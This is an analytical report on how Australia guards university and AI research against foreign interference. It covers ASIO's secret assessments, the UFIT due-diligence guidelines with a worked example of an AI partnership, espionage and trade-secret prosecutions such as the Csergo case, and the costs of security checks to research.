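ASIO could previously make a formal security assessment only to inform certain kinds of government decision, and it had to notify the person or university concerned if the result was unfavourable. The Australian Institute of International Affairs explains that the amendments remove both rules for decisions under the scheme, so ASIO can assess a collaboration secretly and report to the foreign minister. WALGA's *PJCIS review of Foreign Relations Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), a notice from Western Australia's local government association, adds that tribunals and courts are not meant to review ASIO's advice.

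Some of this secrecy may be justified. If an informant has told ASIO that a foreign institute passes research to a weapons laboratory, sharing that with the Australian university could expose the informant. But universities often know things that ASIO doesn't, such as which part of a project the foreign partner can see, so advice that nobody outside government can read is more likely to contain mistakes about the research.

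### The dispute over the "national interest"

The Act does not define "national interest", and eight of the 11 submissions to the PJCIS asked for a clearer definition. Walker-Munro told Times Higher Education that the term "could literally be whatever the minister decides it to be", and that universities get no reasons and no right to appeal. The Queensland University of Technology wanted the Act to limit the term to the security, economic and foreign policy concerns named in the government's explanatory memorandum. It feared that a future minister could otherwise cancel harmless agreements for ideological reasons.

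This fear has some basis, because ministers have used a similarly open-ended power to veto humanities grants they disliked. Parliament took that power from the education minister in 2024 and gave the foreign minister a broad power in 2026.

The old test was not very precise either. The 2020 Act let the minister rely on foreign policy that nobody had written down or published, so a determined minister could already cancel most agreements the scheme covered. In August, when the old test still applied, Wong cited sensitive research and national security, which also sound more like the new test. The amendment may therefore change how easily ministers can defend their decisions more than it changes which decisions they can make.

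In its report, the PJCIS replied that economic resilience, critical technology, research and foreign policy now affect each other in complex ways, and that a test based only on foreign relations might miss some of the benefits and risks. This is a good reason for a broader test, but it doesn't explain why the Act should leave the test undefined, since the Queensland University of Technology's wording would have covered everything the committee listed.

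The committee had little time to consider such points. Its only public hearing took 90 minutes. It reported on 19 August, and both houses had passed the bill by the end of the next day. Labor and the opposition had already blocked a Greens attempt to send the bill to a Senate committee, which would have examined it in more detail.

The Group of Eight, whose members include ANU and Queensland, supported the broader test. Its chief executive, Thomson (2026), argued in *Opening statement* that prosperity, security and research are increasingly connected and that the government needs to consider them together. The Group of Eight's *Go8 submission to the Review of Australia’s Foreign Relations* (2026) added that international partnerships themselves serve the national interest. A university has more room under the new test than under a test of foreign relations to argue that a project would do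 Australia more good than harm.

A university can respond to the government's concerns only if it knows what they are. The Group of Eight asked that universities be given enough information to respond, where security allows. Universities Australia's *Submission to the Review of the Australia’s Foreign Relations* (2026) called for decisions to be proportionate to the risk and, where practicable, to follow consultation with the university. It also objected to section 51A, which lets the minister demand notification of agreements that are normally exempt, and asked that she be allowed to do so only to deal with an identified risk. Times Higher Education counted about 40 proposed amendments that Parliament ignored.

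An anonymous submission called the limits on reviewing ASIO's advice a "clear constitutional overreach" that the High Court could strike down. The Constitution guarantees the High Court's power to review whether federal ministers' decisions are lawful, so a university could probably still argue in that court that the foreign minister had exceeded her authority. The case would be difficult because an undefined test leaves few limits for a minister to exceed, and the university might never see the advice behind the decision.

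Schmidt trusts the security agencies but accepts that they sometimes make mistakes. He has proposed an ombudsman who could see secret material and argue the universities' side. Parliament could also have given universities the written reasons and independent review that it generally gives former defence staff who want to work for foreign governments. Those staff know military secrets, so it is hard to see why the same safeguards would be too dangerous in a decision about an undergraduate chemistry programme.

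## What must universities do themselves?

Ministers review only a small part of universities' work with foreign partners, and universities decide the rest. Laws on exports, cyber security and foreign relations impose some duties on universities but include little detail on how to check a partner or a visitor. Universities mostly follow the voluntary guidelines of the University Foreign Interference Taskforce (UFIT) for those checks.

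### The UFIT Guidelines

UFIT published its first guidelines in 2019 and a more detailed version in November 2021. The current version, the University Foreign Interference Taskforce's *Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference in the Australian University Sector* (2021), has four parts, usually called pillars:

| Pillar | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Governance | Make a senior executive or committee responsible for the risk, brief the university's council, and set out how people report concerns |
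| Communication and education | Train staff and students who work with foreign partners, and tell everyone how to report intimidation |
| Due diligence | Ask at-risk staff about their foreign interests, check partners and technology, and review projects every year |
| Cyber security | Work out who might attack and how, write a strategy for the whole university, and share warnings with others |

Each university decides how much to do, in proportion to its own risk. A university that mainly trains nurses and teachers can reasonably do much less than one with a robotics laboratory.

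The Guidelines are formally voluntary, but in practice universities and their staff can be required to follow them. Universities told the federal Education Department in 2023 that some funding bodies made them declare compliance when they applied for grants. A university can also make the recommendations binding on its own staff, as Curtin University does through its procedures for disclosing foreign interests.

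The Guidelines appeared a year before ChatGPT and do not mention AI. Walker-Munro and Young criticise UFIT for saying nothing when generative AI tools became public and raised new security questions for research. Most of the advice still applies to AI, because questions about ownership and access don't depend on the technology. But the item on export controls is out of date. UFIT tells universities to check whether technology is on the Defence and Strategic Goods List because Australia regulates its export or electronic supply overseas. Since 2024, a university may also need a permit to show listed technology to a visitor in its own laboratory.

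### Checking one AI project

Suppose a foreign company that makes maps from satellite images offers a Tasmanian university A$3 million over three years to develop a computer-vision model that spots changes on the ground, such as new roads or cleared forest. The company would send two engineers to work in the laboratory. The university would contribute a large set of labelled images, and both sides would keep the code and the model weights.

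**Who is the partner?** The research office first checks the company's registration, its directors, and any lawsuits or disputes over intellectual property. It also assesses the company's skill in computer vision. A company well behind the university has more to gain from the project than the university does.

The office also asks the project's leader three questions from the Guidelines, about foreign funding, foreign positions, and links to foreign governments, militaries, police or intelligence agencies. For sensitive technology, the question about positions covers the past five years. Suppose she declares that she used to hold an unpaid advisory post at a university where the company's founder teaches. This risk is small, and UFIT says that identifying a risk need not stop a project, but the office now knows that she may not be the best person to judge the company.

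**Who owns and funds it?** The company describes itself as private on its website. The foreign business register shows that a state investment fund owns 30%, and tender notices suggest that about half its revenue comes from the country's defence ministry. This information is public, but finding it takes someone who can read the language and knows where to look.

**What could the research be used for?** A model that detects new roads could probably also be trained to detect new missile launchers. The office should ask how close the work is to practical use, since a finished model is more immediately useful to an army than a theoretical paper. It also has to check whether export controls or sanctions apply. If neither does, the project is legal and the university has to make its own judgement.

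**Who will have access?** The engineers would need accounts on the laboratory's server, which also holds other groups' work. Some of the labelled images show power stations and water supplies. A state mapping agency provided these images under a licence, and the university may not be allowed to share them at all.

**What conditions would reduce the risk?** UFIT recommends contract terms on intellectual property, on protecting information, and on ending the agreement if a partner gives false information. It also suggests making a partner's staff answer to a senior person at the university. Conditions for this project might look like this:

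| Concern | Condition | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers copy other groups' files | Separate server and accounts, run by the university's own staff | They can still learn from conversations |
| The company obtains the infrastructure images | Train the model only on public images | The model may be less accurate |
| The company claims ownership of everything | Contract divides the intellectual property and puts Australian law first | The contract may be hard to enforce overseas |
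| The company has hidden a military customer | University can end the agreement | The company keeps what it has learned |
| The defence ministry uses the finished model | Contract bans military use | The university has no practical way to check |

The first two conditions are fairly strong because the university controls the server and the images, but the last is weak. The university should therefore approve the project only if it would accept the defence ministry having the results.

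The project's leader shouldn't decide whether it goes ahead, because her group needs the money. UFIT recommends sending higher-risk proposals to a senior person or committee that can weigh the benefits as well as the risks. Here the committee should probably refuse the original offer. It could instead propose a smaller project in which the university uses public images, publishes its methods and hosts no engineers. The company might well decline, which would suggest that it had mainly wanted what the smaller project leaves out.

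The company may change owners or send different engineers after the project is approved, so UFIT recommends a review every year. When the project ends, the university should close the visitors' accounts and ask for its material back. It should also check the names on the project's papers against the people it approved, which takes a few minutes and can reveal collaborators nobody mentioned.

### Three reviews of the sector

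The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) took evidence on universities' security from late 2020 and made 27 recommendations in a unanimous report in March 2022 (PJCIS, 2022). Campus Morning Mail's *Unis must harden up against national security threats* reports that the committee called the sector's response to security risks "reactionary but developing rapidly" (presumably meaning "reactive"). Universities had asked for as little new regulation as possible, and Research Professional News' *Committee says some institutions are not taking foreign interference seriously* reports that the committee dismissed these appeals.

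The committee wanted much more public evidence, so it recommended an annual report on harassment and censorship linked to foreign interference, and regular audits of universities' security with published findings. The Australian Government (2023) supported 12 of the 27 recommendations and another nine in principle, but only "noted" these two. It was concerned that publishing audits could unfairly harm universities' reputations. It also noted the committee's call to cancel Monash University's agreement with the aircraft maker COMAC, replying that their research projects would end in the first half of 2023.

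Without independent audits, the public has had to rely largely on what universities report about themselves. For the Department of Education's *Report on implementation of the Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference* (2023), officials sent a 20-question survey to all 42 universities, held discussions with 101 people from the universities and interviewed nine government agencies. All the universities replied, and all were taking steps to follow the Guidelines. But Home Affairs officials sat in on several discussions, which may have discouraged universities from admitting failures.

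The problems universities did admit are more informative. Some had collected declarations of foreign interests but didn't know how to use them. Others had paid consultants because they couldn't develop their own checks. One university reported that more than 85% of its staff had completed a voluntary declaration, but anyone with something to hide could skip it. Some agencies warned that universities might underestimate their own risk, a serious weakness in guidelines that let each university set its own level of protection.

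In April and May 2024 the department sent a five-question survey to the same universities, and 39 replied. It then held workshops with 113 people from 36 universities. The results are in the Department of Education's *Pulse Check on the implementation of the Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference*:

| Reported by universities for the past year | Number of 39 |
|---|---|
| Introduced, reviewed or updated measures against foreign interference | 36 |
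| Spent more on cyber security than on any other pillar | 20 |
| Met new or emerging barriers to following the Guidelines | 19 |
| Had difficulty with due diligence | 11 |
| Faced a growing burden of compliance | 10 |
| Needed more training, briefings or case studies | 10 |

The 19 universities are the source of the widely quoted figure that 49% face barriers. The survey question was about new or emerging barriers, so a university with an old problem could answer no, and one that had begun checking partners more carefully could easily answer yes. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of universities were failing to follow the Guidelines. The department warned against treating the survey's data as "quantitative or final", because universities reported on themselves and often answered in their own words.

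None of the three reviews tested whether the checks catch dangerous projects. Walker-Munro has since looked for evidence in published research. Times Higher Education's *University registration may hinge on research security safeguards* (2026) reports that he found dozens of potentially concerning ARC grants awarded since the 2021 Guidelines. Some grants that had listed no Chinese partner produced papers with authors from institutions affiliated with China's military. Some collaborations with institutions in Iran and Russia continued despite assurances that they would stop.

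One grant paid for research on robots that fly like insects. The Chinese collaborators' institutions later developed a mosquito-sized drone for covert military operations. This doesn't show that the Australian research helped, and Walker-Munro doesn't accuse anyone in his examples of breaking the law or acting unethically. He chose the examples to provoke discussion, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they support his complaint that universities monitor collaborations poorly after a project begins. Approval at the start has limited use if a new partner can join in the second year without anyone telling the research office.

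### What universities can't find out

Even a careful research office can miss risks that security agencies know about. ASIO may know that a company is a front for a foreign military, while the university sees an ordinary website. In Future Campus' *Leading with openness, not fear*, Ross McLennan, who runs research services at Macquarie University, argues that secrecy provisions prevent agencies from giving universities tailored advice. Universities then fall back on blunt bans, he says, which stop legitimate work and still miss real risks.

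Universities had a similar problem in August 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *PhDs in limbo amid vague national security warnings* (2026), the government sent them letters warning about foreign doctoral students but left them unsure whether students from countries under sanctions were banned. Several universities paused applications from Iran. An Iranian applicant in a harmless field could therefore lose a place because the university was unsure of the rules.

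ASIO's staff commit an offence if they pass on intelligence without authority, but the head of ASIO can authorise them to do so. Recipients of classified details also need a security clearance, and some smaller universities told the 2023 review that they had nobody with one. Agencies can avoid this problem by removing the sensitive details, as the Australian Signals Directorate did when it used previously secret intelligence in its warnings about cyber attacks. ASIO may find this harder, because a warning about one professor can reveal an informant, unlike a warning about faulty software.

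Universities also struggle to warn one another about security threats. In Times Higher Education's *Privacy law ‘bars information sharing’ about security threats* (2025), Walker-Munro says the federal Privacy Act stops universities from sharing the results of their checks "in almost every case".

He is right about part of the problem, although the federal Act does not cover most public universities. They are state bodies, and most follow similar state privacy laws. Under these laws, a university that collects personal information to assess an application generally can't disclose it for an unrelated purpose. Exceptions include cases where the person consents, another law authorises the disclosure or, under some of these laws, the university suspects serious misconduct. A vague worry about an applicant's former laboratory would probably not qualify.

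But privacy law protects information about people, so it doesn't generally stop a university from warning others about a company, a research institute or a method. The university that refused a foreign company's AI supercomputer could have told every other university about the offer without naming any individual. Universities could also ask applicants to agree to limited sharing of their information, although consent means less if an applicant can't get a place without giving it.

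Universities sometimes choose not to discuss cyber attacks with each other. In the 2023 review, they cited risks to their reputation and business as reasons. They are more willing to share general advice. In 2024, 38 of the 39 universities wanted to join a forum on foreign interference, and 33 would have shared materials or methods there. Some universities in Western Australia already held such meetings every three months.

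Walker-Munro suggests copying the Fintel Alliance, in which bank staff and the government's financial intelligence agency discuss money laundering threats. Bank staff can't repeat everything they hear, but they can give their colleagues a usable version. Home Affairs already runs a similar group for education and research, and Walker-Munro thinks it could play the same role. He said in 2025 that the department didn't yet seem willing.

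UFIT could also do more. Walker-Munro and Young think its advice doesn't reach the staff who check partners partly because its members are mostly senior people such as vice-chancellors. According to the Higher Education Standards Committee, UFIT has begun a "strategic refresh" to give clearer, more frequent guidance and let members discuss sensitive risks. The refresh was still under way in September 2026.

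### Should research security be a condition of registration?

Education minister Jason Clare has asked the Australian Tertiary Education Commission, a new advisory body, whether research security should become part of the Threshold Standards for registration. The commission passed the question to the Higher Education Standards Committee, which released a consultation paper in August 2026.

The standards already require secure information systems, sound management of research partnerships and general risk management, but they don't mention research security, national security or cyber security. The committee is considering a brief, general requirement for all registered institutions and more specific and enforceable ones for universities, where most of the risk is. It asked how to strengthen existing checks while protecting staff and students, how to avoid duplicating other rules, and what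 could go wrong, but it did not propose any wording.

The last two questions matter because universities already deal with export controls, sanctions, grant conditions and the Foreign Arrangements Scheme. Their earlier statements suggest how they probably responded. Universities Australia (2021) praised the Guidelines as "proportionate and carefully tailored", and universities told the 2023 review that they wanted the Guidelines to stay voluntary. After the PJCIS proposed audits by the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which registers universities, the Group of Eight's chief executive objected that giving the job to a regulator "changes everything", according to Times Higher Education's *Australia’s security straitjacket causes consternation*.

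The government has since moved to strengthen TEQSA without announcing a decision on research security. In *Address to TEQSA Conference 2026*, delivered on 17 November, Clare (2026) said a new bill would make compliance with the Threshold Standards a condition of registration for universities. TEQSA could order a university to fix a breach, and the largest civil penalties would rise to more than A$2 million. On research security, Clare spoke only about his powers over ARC grants.

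The government introduced the bill on Parliament's last sitting day of 2026. Norton (2026), in *TEQSA reform legislation*, sees it as a remedy for gaps in TEQSA's powers, while a Times Higher Education headline, *Canberra backpedals on strengthened regulatory ‘tools’* (2026), presents it as a retreat. Submissions to a Senate inquiry are due on 15 January 2027. If Parliament passes the bill and the government later adds research security to the standards, a university with poor safeguards could face an order or a fine. TEQSA would be very unlikely to deregister a large university over this, because deregistration would harm tens of thousands of students.

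The best argument for keeping the Guidelines voluntary is that good security depends on judgement and trust. A researcher who receives a strange offer from overseas needs to feel safe telling the research office about it. If the university fears a fine, it may add more forms and refuse unusual projects, including many harmless ones. Supporters also say guidance can adapt quickly to new threats, but this is less convincing because UFIT has not replaced its Guidelines since 2021.

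One argument for a compulsory minimum is that universities have a reason to do too little, even when they take the threat seriously. A university that checks a partner properly bears the cost and may lose a grant, but if it doesn't check and the partner takes something important, much of the harm falls on the rest of the country. A careless university also undermines the others, because people they refuse can go there. The ARC's rules cover only research that the ARC funds, which leaves out projects like the one with the mapping company.

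This is a good argument for a small number of compulsory duties. The standards could require every research university to put a named executive in charge, collect declarations of foreign interests, and check higher-risk projects before they start and each year after that. The university would still decide which projects to accept. Most universities say they already do much of this, so the extra cost should be modest. TEQSA could ask them for proof.

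But TEQSA would find it much easier to confirm that a university has a committee than to judge whether the committee makes sensible decisions about AI. When the government rejected TEQSA audits in 2023, it said the agency lacked the legal remit, capacity and expertise. The new bill could help with the legal remit, but TEQSA would still need to hire people who understand research security, or borrow them from agencies such as Home Affairs.

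## When is taking technology a crime, and why are there so few prosecutions?

Someone who takes technology for a foreign state can go to prison, in the worst cases for life. In 2018 Parliament rewrote the espionage offences in the federal Criminal Code and created new offences covering foreign interference, help for foreign spies and the theft of trade secrets. The 2018 Act added 28 offences, including those for sabotage, according to LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press*. By September 2026 courts had convicted two people of foreign interference offences under the Act, and neither had stolen any technology.

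### The main offences

Most of these offences involve a "foreign principal", which covers foreign governments, companies they control, and foreign political parties. Under the Code, people are reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without justification.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with security information (section 91.1) | Dealing with information that is classified or concerns national security, so that it reaches a foreign principal | Intends to harm Australia's national security or help another country's | Life |
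| | | Reckless about either | 25 years |
| Espionage with any information (91.2) | Dealing with any information, so that it reaches a foreign principal | Intends to harm Australia's national security | 25 years |
| | | Reckless about the harm | 20 years |
| Foreign interference (92.2 and 92.3) | Covert, deceptive or threatening conduct for a foreign principal | Intends to influence politics, support foreign intelligence or harm national security | 20 years |
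| | | Reckless about any of these | 15 years |
| Supporting a foreign intelligence agency (92.7 and 92.8) | Giving the agency resources or other material support | Knows what the agency is | 15 years |
| | | Reckless about what it is | 10 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (92A.1) | Taking, copying, buying, selling or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign government or a body it controls | Dishonest, and at least reckless about the secrecy and the foreign link | 15 years |

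The trade secrets offence suits commercial AI best because prosecutors don't have to show harm to national security, but it applies only when a foreign government is involved. Australia has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, so a company that loses them to an ordinary rival usually has to sue.

### An engineer copies the code

Suppose an engineer at a Brisbane start-up copies the code and weights of a model that steers farm drones around obstacles. A month later he joins a foreign robotics company. The company calls itself private, but a provincial government owns 60% of it through two holding companies. To convict him of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors would have to prove four things beyond reasonable doubt:

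1. **He was dishonest.** Ordinary people must regard what he did as dishonest, and he must have known that. He might say his contract let him keep samples of his work.
2. **The information was secret and valuable.** If the start-up had only adapted a public model, its own adjustments may be all that qualifies.
3. **The start-up had made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.** If the whole staff shared one password, this could be hard to prove.
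4. **He acted for a foreign government, or with its direction or money.** A company that a government controls counts as part of that government for this purpose.

The case is most likely to fail on the last point. A 60% stake should be enough, but a 30% stake might not be. The ownership records are also in a country with little reason to help Australian police. The engineer must also have known there was a substantial risk that a state was behind the company, and he could point to its website to deny that. If he copied the files before he had any contact with the company, he may have been acting only for himself. Prosecutors would then have to prove that he later disclosed the files to his new employer.

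The other charges have different weaknesses. For espionage under section 91.2, the code needn't be secret, but the engineer must at least have been reckless about harming Australia's national security. Prosecutors could argue this for drone navigation, but much less easily for software that sorts ore. Foreign interference requires a link to politics, intelligence or national security, and helping a company sell better drones may not provide one. The charge of supporting an intelligence agency fails unless the company was working for one and the engineer knew of that risk.

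Prosecutors might prefer a charge that doesn't involve a foreign state. Under the Corporations Act, an employee who dishonestly uses a company's information to gain an advantage also faces up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show that he used the files and didn't merely copy them, but they wouldn't need evidence about who owned his new employer. If the code is on the export control list, sending it overseas could also be a crime. The number of cases under the 2018 Act may therefore understate how often technology theft reaches court.

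American prosecutors also struggle to prove the foreign link. Ritti (2026), in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, examined nearly three decades of cases and found that the elements that turn trade secret theft into a national security crime are difficult to prove. But the United States also has an ordinary trade secret theft offence that prosecutors can use instead.

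University research is harder to protect this way. Academics who met the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) in 2025 discussed barriers to prosecuting its theft, according to INSLM's *Review of Australia's espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and theft of trade secrets*. The record of the discussion doesn't list the barriers, but two seem likely. Research that a group plans to publish may have no commercial value to lose, and an open laboratory may have made little effort to keep its research secret.

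### Who has been charged

World Socialist Web Site's *Australian government plans harsher foreign interference laws* (2026), a hostile account of the legislation, reports two convictions and five other prosecutions under way in July 2026. At most three of these seven cases seem to have much to do with technology, and none is known to involve AI, a university laboratory or the trade secrets offence.

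The first person convicted was Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman, for preparing for foreign interference. He had arranged a photo opportunity with a federal minister who might later become more senior. The second was Alexander Csergo, who wrote reports on subjects including the AUKUS submarines. In July 2024, police charged two of the remaining defendants, an army private and her husband, with preparing for espionage. Police allege that he logged into her army account while she was in Russia and sent her defence material. Another case from 2025 concerns alleged spying on a Buddhist group in Canberra.

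Britain has brought more cases than Australia in less time. Its Home Office has reported ten people charged and four convicted under a law passed in 2023. But some of those convictions followed an arson attack on a London warehouse, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either country prosecutes technology theft.

### The Csergo case

Csergo, a marketing executive, was living in Shanghai in November 2021 when a woman claiming to be from a Chinese think tank contacted him on LinkedIn. Bolza and Wark, in *Australian businessman a Chinese spy asset, jury finds*, report that he then wrote fake, plagiarised reports for two people he knew only as Ken and Evelyn. He met them in empty cafes, exchanged thousands of messages with them and accepted cash in envelopes, according to Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026). In 2023 he moved back to Sydney with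 a "shopping list" of topics from Ken, which police found three weeks after he arrived.

Csergo said much of the information in his reports was public, but that wasn't a complete defence because foreign interference doesn't have to involve a secret. It was harder for prosecutors to prove whom Ken and Evelyn worked for, since both were presumably out of reach in China. Newsday (2026) reported that the jury found Csergo "should have suspected" they worked for China's Ministry of State Security. But recklessness requires that he was aware of the risk himself. There was some evidence of this, because he had suspected that somebody cleared the cafes before their meetings.

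Csergo's case took nearly three years to reach a verdict. Police can arrest and charge someone with these offences, but the case can't proceed towards trial without the Attorney-General's written consent. Consent was still pending in October 2023, about six months after his arrest. The rule lets the Attorney-General stop a misguided prosecution under very broad laws, but the accused may wait in prison, as Csergo did.

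Walker-Munro and Young, who describe him as a researcher, list two more causes of delay. First, the charge was complicated, and in March 2024 prosecutors dropped the allegation that he had prejudiced national security, presumably leaving them to argue that he had supported Chinese intelligence. Second, putting the case before a jury raised security concerns, because jurors have to see enough evidence to reach a verdict even if the judge closes the court to the public.

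On 13 March 2026 the jury found Csergo guilty of reckless foreign interference. On 10 September the District Court sentenced him to three years and six months in prison, with parole possible from October. The maximum penalty was 15 years. His sentence was about as long as the time since his arrest. No appeal appears to be public.

### Why ASIO often confronts suspects instead

Prosecutions are rare partly because authorities may be able to protect technology by intervening early, while a trial that ends three years later can't stop it from leaving the country. If ASIO officers visit a Brisbane engineer the day before he flies out with a stolen model, they may keep the code in Australia. They need much less evidence than a jury would, and they don't have to reveal an informant or a surveillance method in court. Often the person who most deserves prosecution is also overseas or has diplomatic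 immunity.

Under a compulsory questioning warrant, ASIO can make a person answer its questions even if they have never been charged, and refusing is a crime. The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026), an opinion article critical of the change, reports that the Senate passed a bill on 20 August 2026 making these powers permanent. What people say under such a warrant generally can't be used to convict them, so questioning is more useful for stopping an operation than for punishing those involved.

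Burgess says that suspects who learn ASIO is watching them usually stop. This is plausible, because an identified spy is of little use to a foreign service. But his figures don't show how well the approach works. Walker-Munro and Young quote his 2024 claim that the Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce had completed more than 120 operations and that successful disruptions had risen by 265%. Without a starting number, the rise could be from 20 to 73 or from two to about seven. ASIO belongs to the taskforce, so it is also assessing its own work.

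Someone who stops after a visit from ASIO may have given up or just become more careful, and the foreign service can recruit somebody else. Confrontation is therefore more likely to end individual operations than to reduce the total amount of spying. ASIO could help outsiders judge its effect, without identifying anyone, by publishing how many disruptions involved technology and how many of the people it confronted later came to its attention again.

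Disruption also involves no trial, so a researcher whom ASIO wrongly suspects may lose a security clearance or a job without the chance to answer the allegation in court. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can examine ASIO's files and investigate complaints, but the public rarely learns the result of an individual case.

### What the Monitor found

The 2018 Act provided for a review by the Monitor (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018). Jake Blight, who held the post until November 2026, began the review in February 2025. His report, which made 20 recommendations, reached Parliament on 23 July 2026. He found most of the offences necessary but parts of the law too complex, too broad or redundant (INSLM, *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences*, 2026).

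Blight told LSJ Online that section 91.2 could apply to journalists. Anything on the internet is available to foreign governments, so a reporter who exposes fraud in a defence contract could face 20 years in prison for being reckless about harm to national security. National security includes Australia's relations with other countries. Blight wants espionage offences to exclude public interest journalism and academic publication. The exclusion for academic publication matters to AI researchers because publishing a dual-use method also makes it available to foreign governments.

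He also objected to making security classification part of a crime. Tens of thousands of officials can classify a document without recording why, so in effect they help decide what is criminal. He found it unclear whether "covert" conduct has to be sinister or merely private, which worries businesses that keep ordinary deals confidential.

Another recommendation is to repeal some offences of preparing for a crime, including preparing for foreign interference. In INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression*, Blight objects to laws that punish people for "preparing to prepare". He told LSJ Online that the main interference offence already covers any conduct on the path to interference, so there is little reason for a separate offence of preparing for it. Duong's conviction, one of only two so far, was for that separate offence.

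The World Socialist Web Site is only partly right to present the report as a plan for harsher laws, though Blight does want two new offences. One would cover foreign governments that pressure people into leaving Australia. The other would raise the maximum penalty for any serious federal crime committed on behalf of a foreign power. The second could help with technology theft, because prosecutors could base the Brisbane case on the engineer's misuse of company information and seek a higher penalty if they could also prove the foreign link.

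But they would still have to prove that link. Blight rejected suggestions to drop it from the offences to make convictions easier, saying, "The fact they're hard to prove isn't a problem." That is reasonable for crimes with such long sentences, though it means prosecutions will probably remain rare. His published summary doesn't single out the trade secrets offence for change.

The Law Council of Australia supported most of the recommendations. The Strategist's *2018 offences should be retained in a new age of espionage* (2025), written during the review, argued for keeping and refining the offences, which is similar to what Blight proposed. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the government would "carefully consider" the report. Blight hoped for a response before his term ended, but none appears to be public.

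### The Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme

In 2018 Parliament also created the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, a public register for people who try to influence Australian politics on behalf of foreign governments, political parties or related bodies. For example, a consultant whom a foreign government pays to lobby ministers about export controls may have to register. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it could do little about technology theft, because copying code isn't political influence and so doesn't require registration.

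The scheme hasn't worked well for politics either. In March 2024 the PJCIS concluded that it "has failed to achieve its intended purpose with little of consequence apparent", as Walker-Munro and Young report. Much of the evidence to the committee described a heavy compliance burden that produced little transparency. People have to decide for themselves that they must register, so the burden falls mainly on those willing to be open. Someone working secretly for a foreign state is unlikely to disclose that on a public website, even though knowingly failing to register is a crime. The committee called for "substantial reform" rather than abolition, according to Parliament of Australia's *Committee recommends 'substantial reform' to foreign influence transparency scheme* (2024).

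## What do the controls cost research, and what do other countries do differently?

The best-documented effect of Australia's controls on research is delay. Researchers wait longer for grants and visas, and some partners and recruits give up. Much less is known about what universities spend on security, and almost nothing about the projects researchers never proposed because they expected trouble. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States face the same trade-off and have made different choices. The Dutch government dropped its main plan in 2026 because it would have cost too much and achieved too little.

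### Slower grants

Security checks have brought back the long, unpredictable waits for ARC grants that researchers hoped were over after Parliament gave most grant approvals to the ARC's board in 2024. Times Higher Education's *Grant delays feared as ARC ramps up ‘due diligence’* (2026) reports that some schemes now take four to six months longer to process. The ARC used to tell applicants to expect results within a window of about two weeks, and that window is now three months. Part of the delay comes from waiting for advice from border protection and foreign affairs agencies.

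Few applications need those checks. The ARC's deputy chief executive, Anthony Murphett, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that "definitely less than 10 per cent" present a risk. The ARC's chair, Peter Shergold, said the council would keep releasing the others without delay.

Three months later the ARC appears to have done the opposite, holding back everyone's results because of a handful of doubtful applications. According to Times Higher Education's *Grant vetoes add to delays and confusion for Australian research* (2026), hundreds of applicants to the second 2025 round of Linkage Projects waited six months for their results after a committee had chosen the winners. First-round applicants had waited three months.

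Suppose a round has 100 successful projects and ten need three more months of checks. Holding back the whole round instead of just those ten increases the total delay from 30 project-months to 300 without improving security. The ARC may have wanted to avoid revealing whom it was investigating, since anyone missing from the first announcement could guess why, but it had accepted that risk in earlier rounds.

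Delays affect Linkage Projects more than most grants because they need an outside partner, often a company, that has to keep money and staff available. Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi said that some multi-year grants would take half as long to process as to carry out. In AI, someone else could publish the proposed method during a year's wait.

### What the checks cost

There appears to be no public total for what Australian universities spend on research security. One university, Monash, examined 26,000 arrangements for the Foreign Arrangements Scheme. Assuming each took 15 minutes, that would have required roughly 6,500 hours of staff time, or nearly four people working full time for a year.

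The Dutch government estimated that screening people would cost it €15.3 million a year for about 8,000 checks, plus €7.9 million to set up the system, according to Delta's *A new nationwide screening for knowledge security will be introduced*. Universities would have spent another €8.1 million a year and €32 million at the start, according to Cursor's *Netherlands at risk of becoming administrative country*. The combined annual costs come to about €2,900 per check. This is probably too low, because the education minister later said the costs would be higher than expected.

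Even so, €2,900 is about two months of an Australian doctoral stipend. Most laboratories would probably lose more by waiting six months for a student than by paying for the check.

### Research with China

The ARC has funded 1,468 research collaborations with China since 2014, most of them in engineering and computing, according to *Taxpayer funds bankrolled university research with China, Russia and Iran* (Bita, 2026). China accounts for nearly all of the roughly 1,500 projects in the story. Computing is the closest category to AI, but it includes much other research.

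ARC-funded science and technology projects with Chinese collaborators have declined substantially since 2019 (Cooney-O'Donoghue 2024), but Strider found that the number of joint papers with China's defence-linked institutions has been steady since 2020. Both findings can be right, because researchers can write a paper together without an ARC grant and papers often appear years after the funding. Caution over grants may have moved some collaboration outside the ARC's oversight without ending it. The pandemic and poor diplomatic relations could also explain part of the decline in funded projects.

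James Laurenceson, of the Australia-China Relations Institute, argues that a small country can keep up with leading research only by collaborating, and that more and more of that research is done in China. His first claim is hard to dispute, because Australia produces only about 2% of the world's AI publications and reading the rest is a poor substitute for knowing the people who wrote them.

China's research strength varies by field. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) reports that Chinese institutions hold all ten of the top places in chemistry in the Nature Index, which counts papers in 145 leading journals. American institutions still lead in health and biology. Wagner and Simon also note that about 57% of citations to Chinese papers come from within China, compared with a domestic share of 37% for American papers. The index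 is a poor guide to AI because researchers in that field publish much of their best work at conferences. For Australian AI, the stronger evidence is that more than half of the elite researchers with an Australian graduate degree did their first degree in China.

Laurenceson also told Pearlman that the government has cancelled agreements without plainly saying that it still supports scientific research with China. Universities may therefore conclude that they should avoid all such research.

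Even if much of this is true, the best security argument is that few projects need restricting. Laurenceson himself wrote that universities "overwhelmingly" do no research covered by defence trade controls (Laurenceson (2024), in *Unis take foreign interference risks seriously*). If that is right, Australia could stop the most dangerous work and keep nearly all the rest. Walker-Munro would accept barring Chinese academics from research on guided weapons, for example, but not necessarily from projects on geopolitics.

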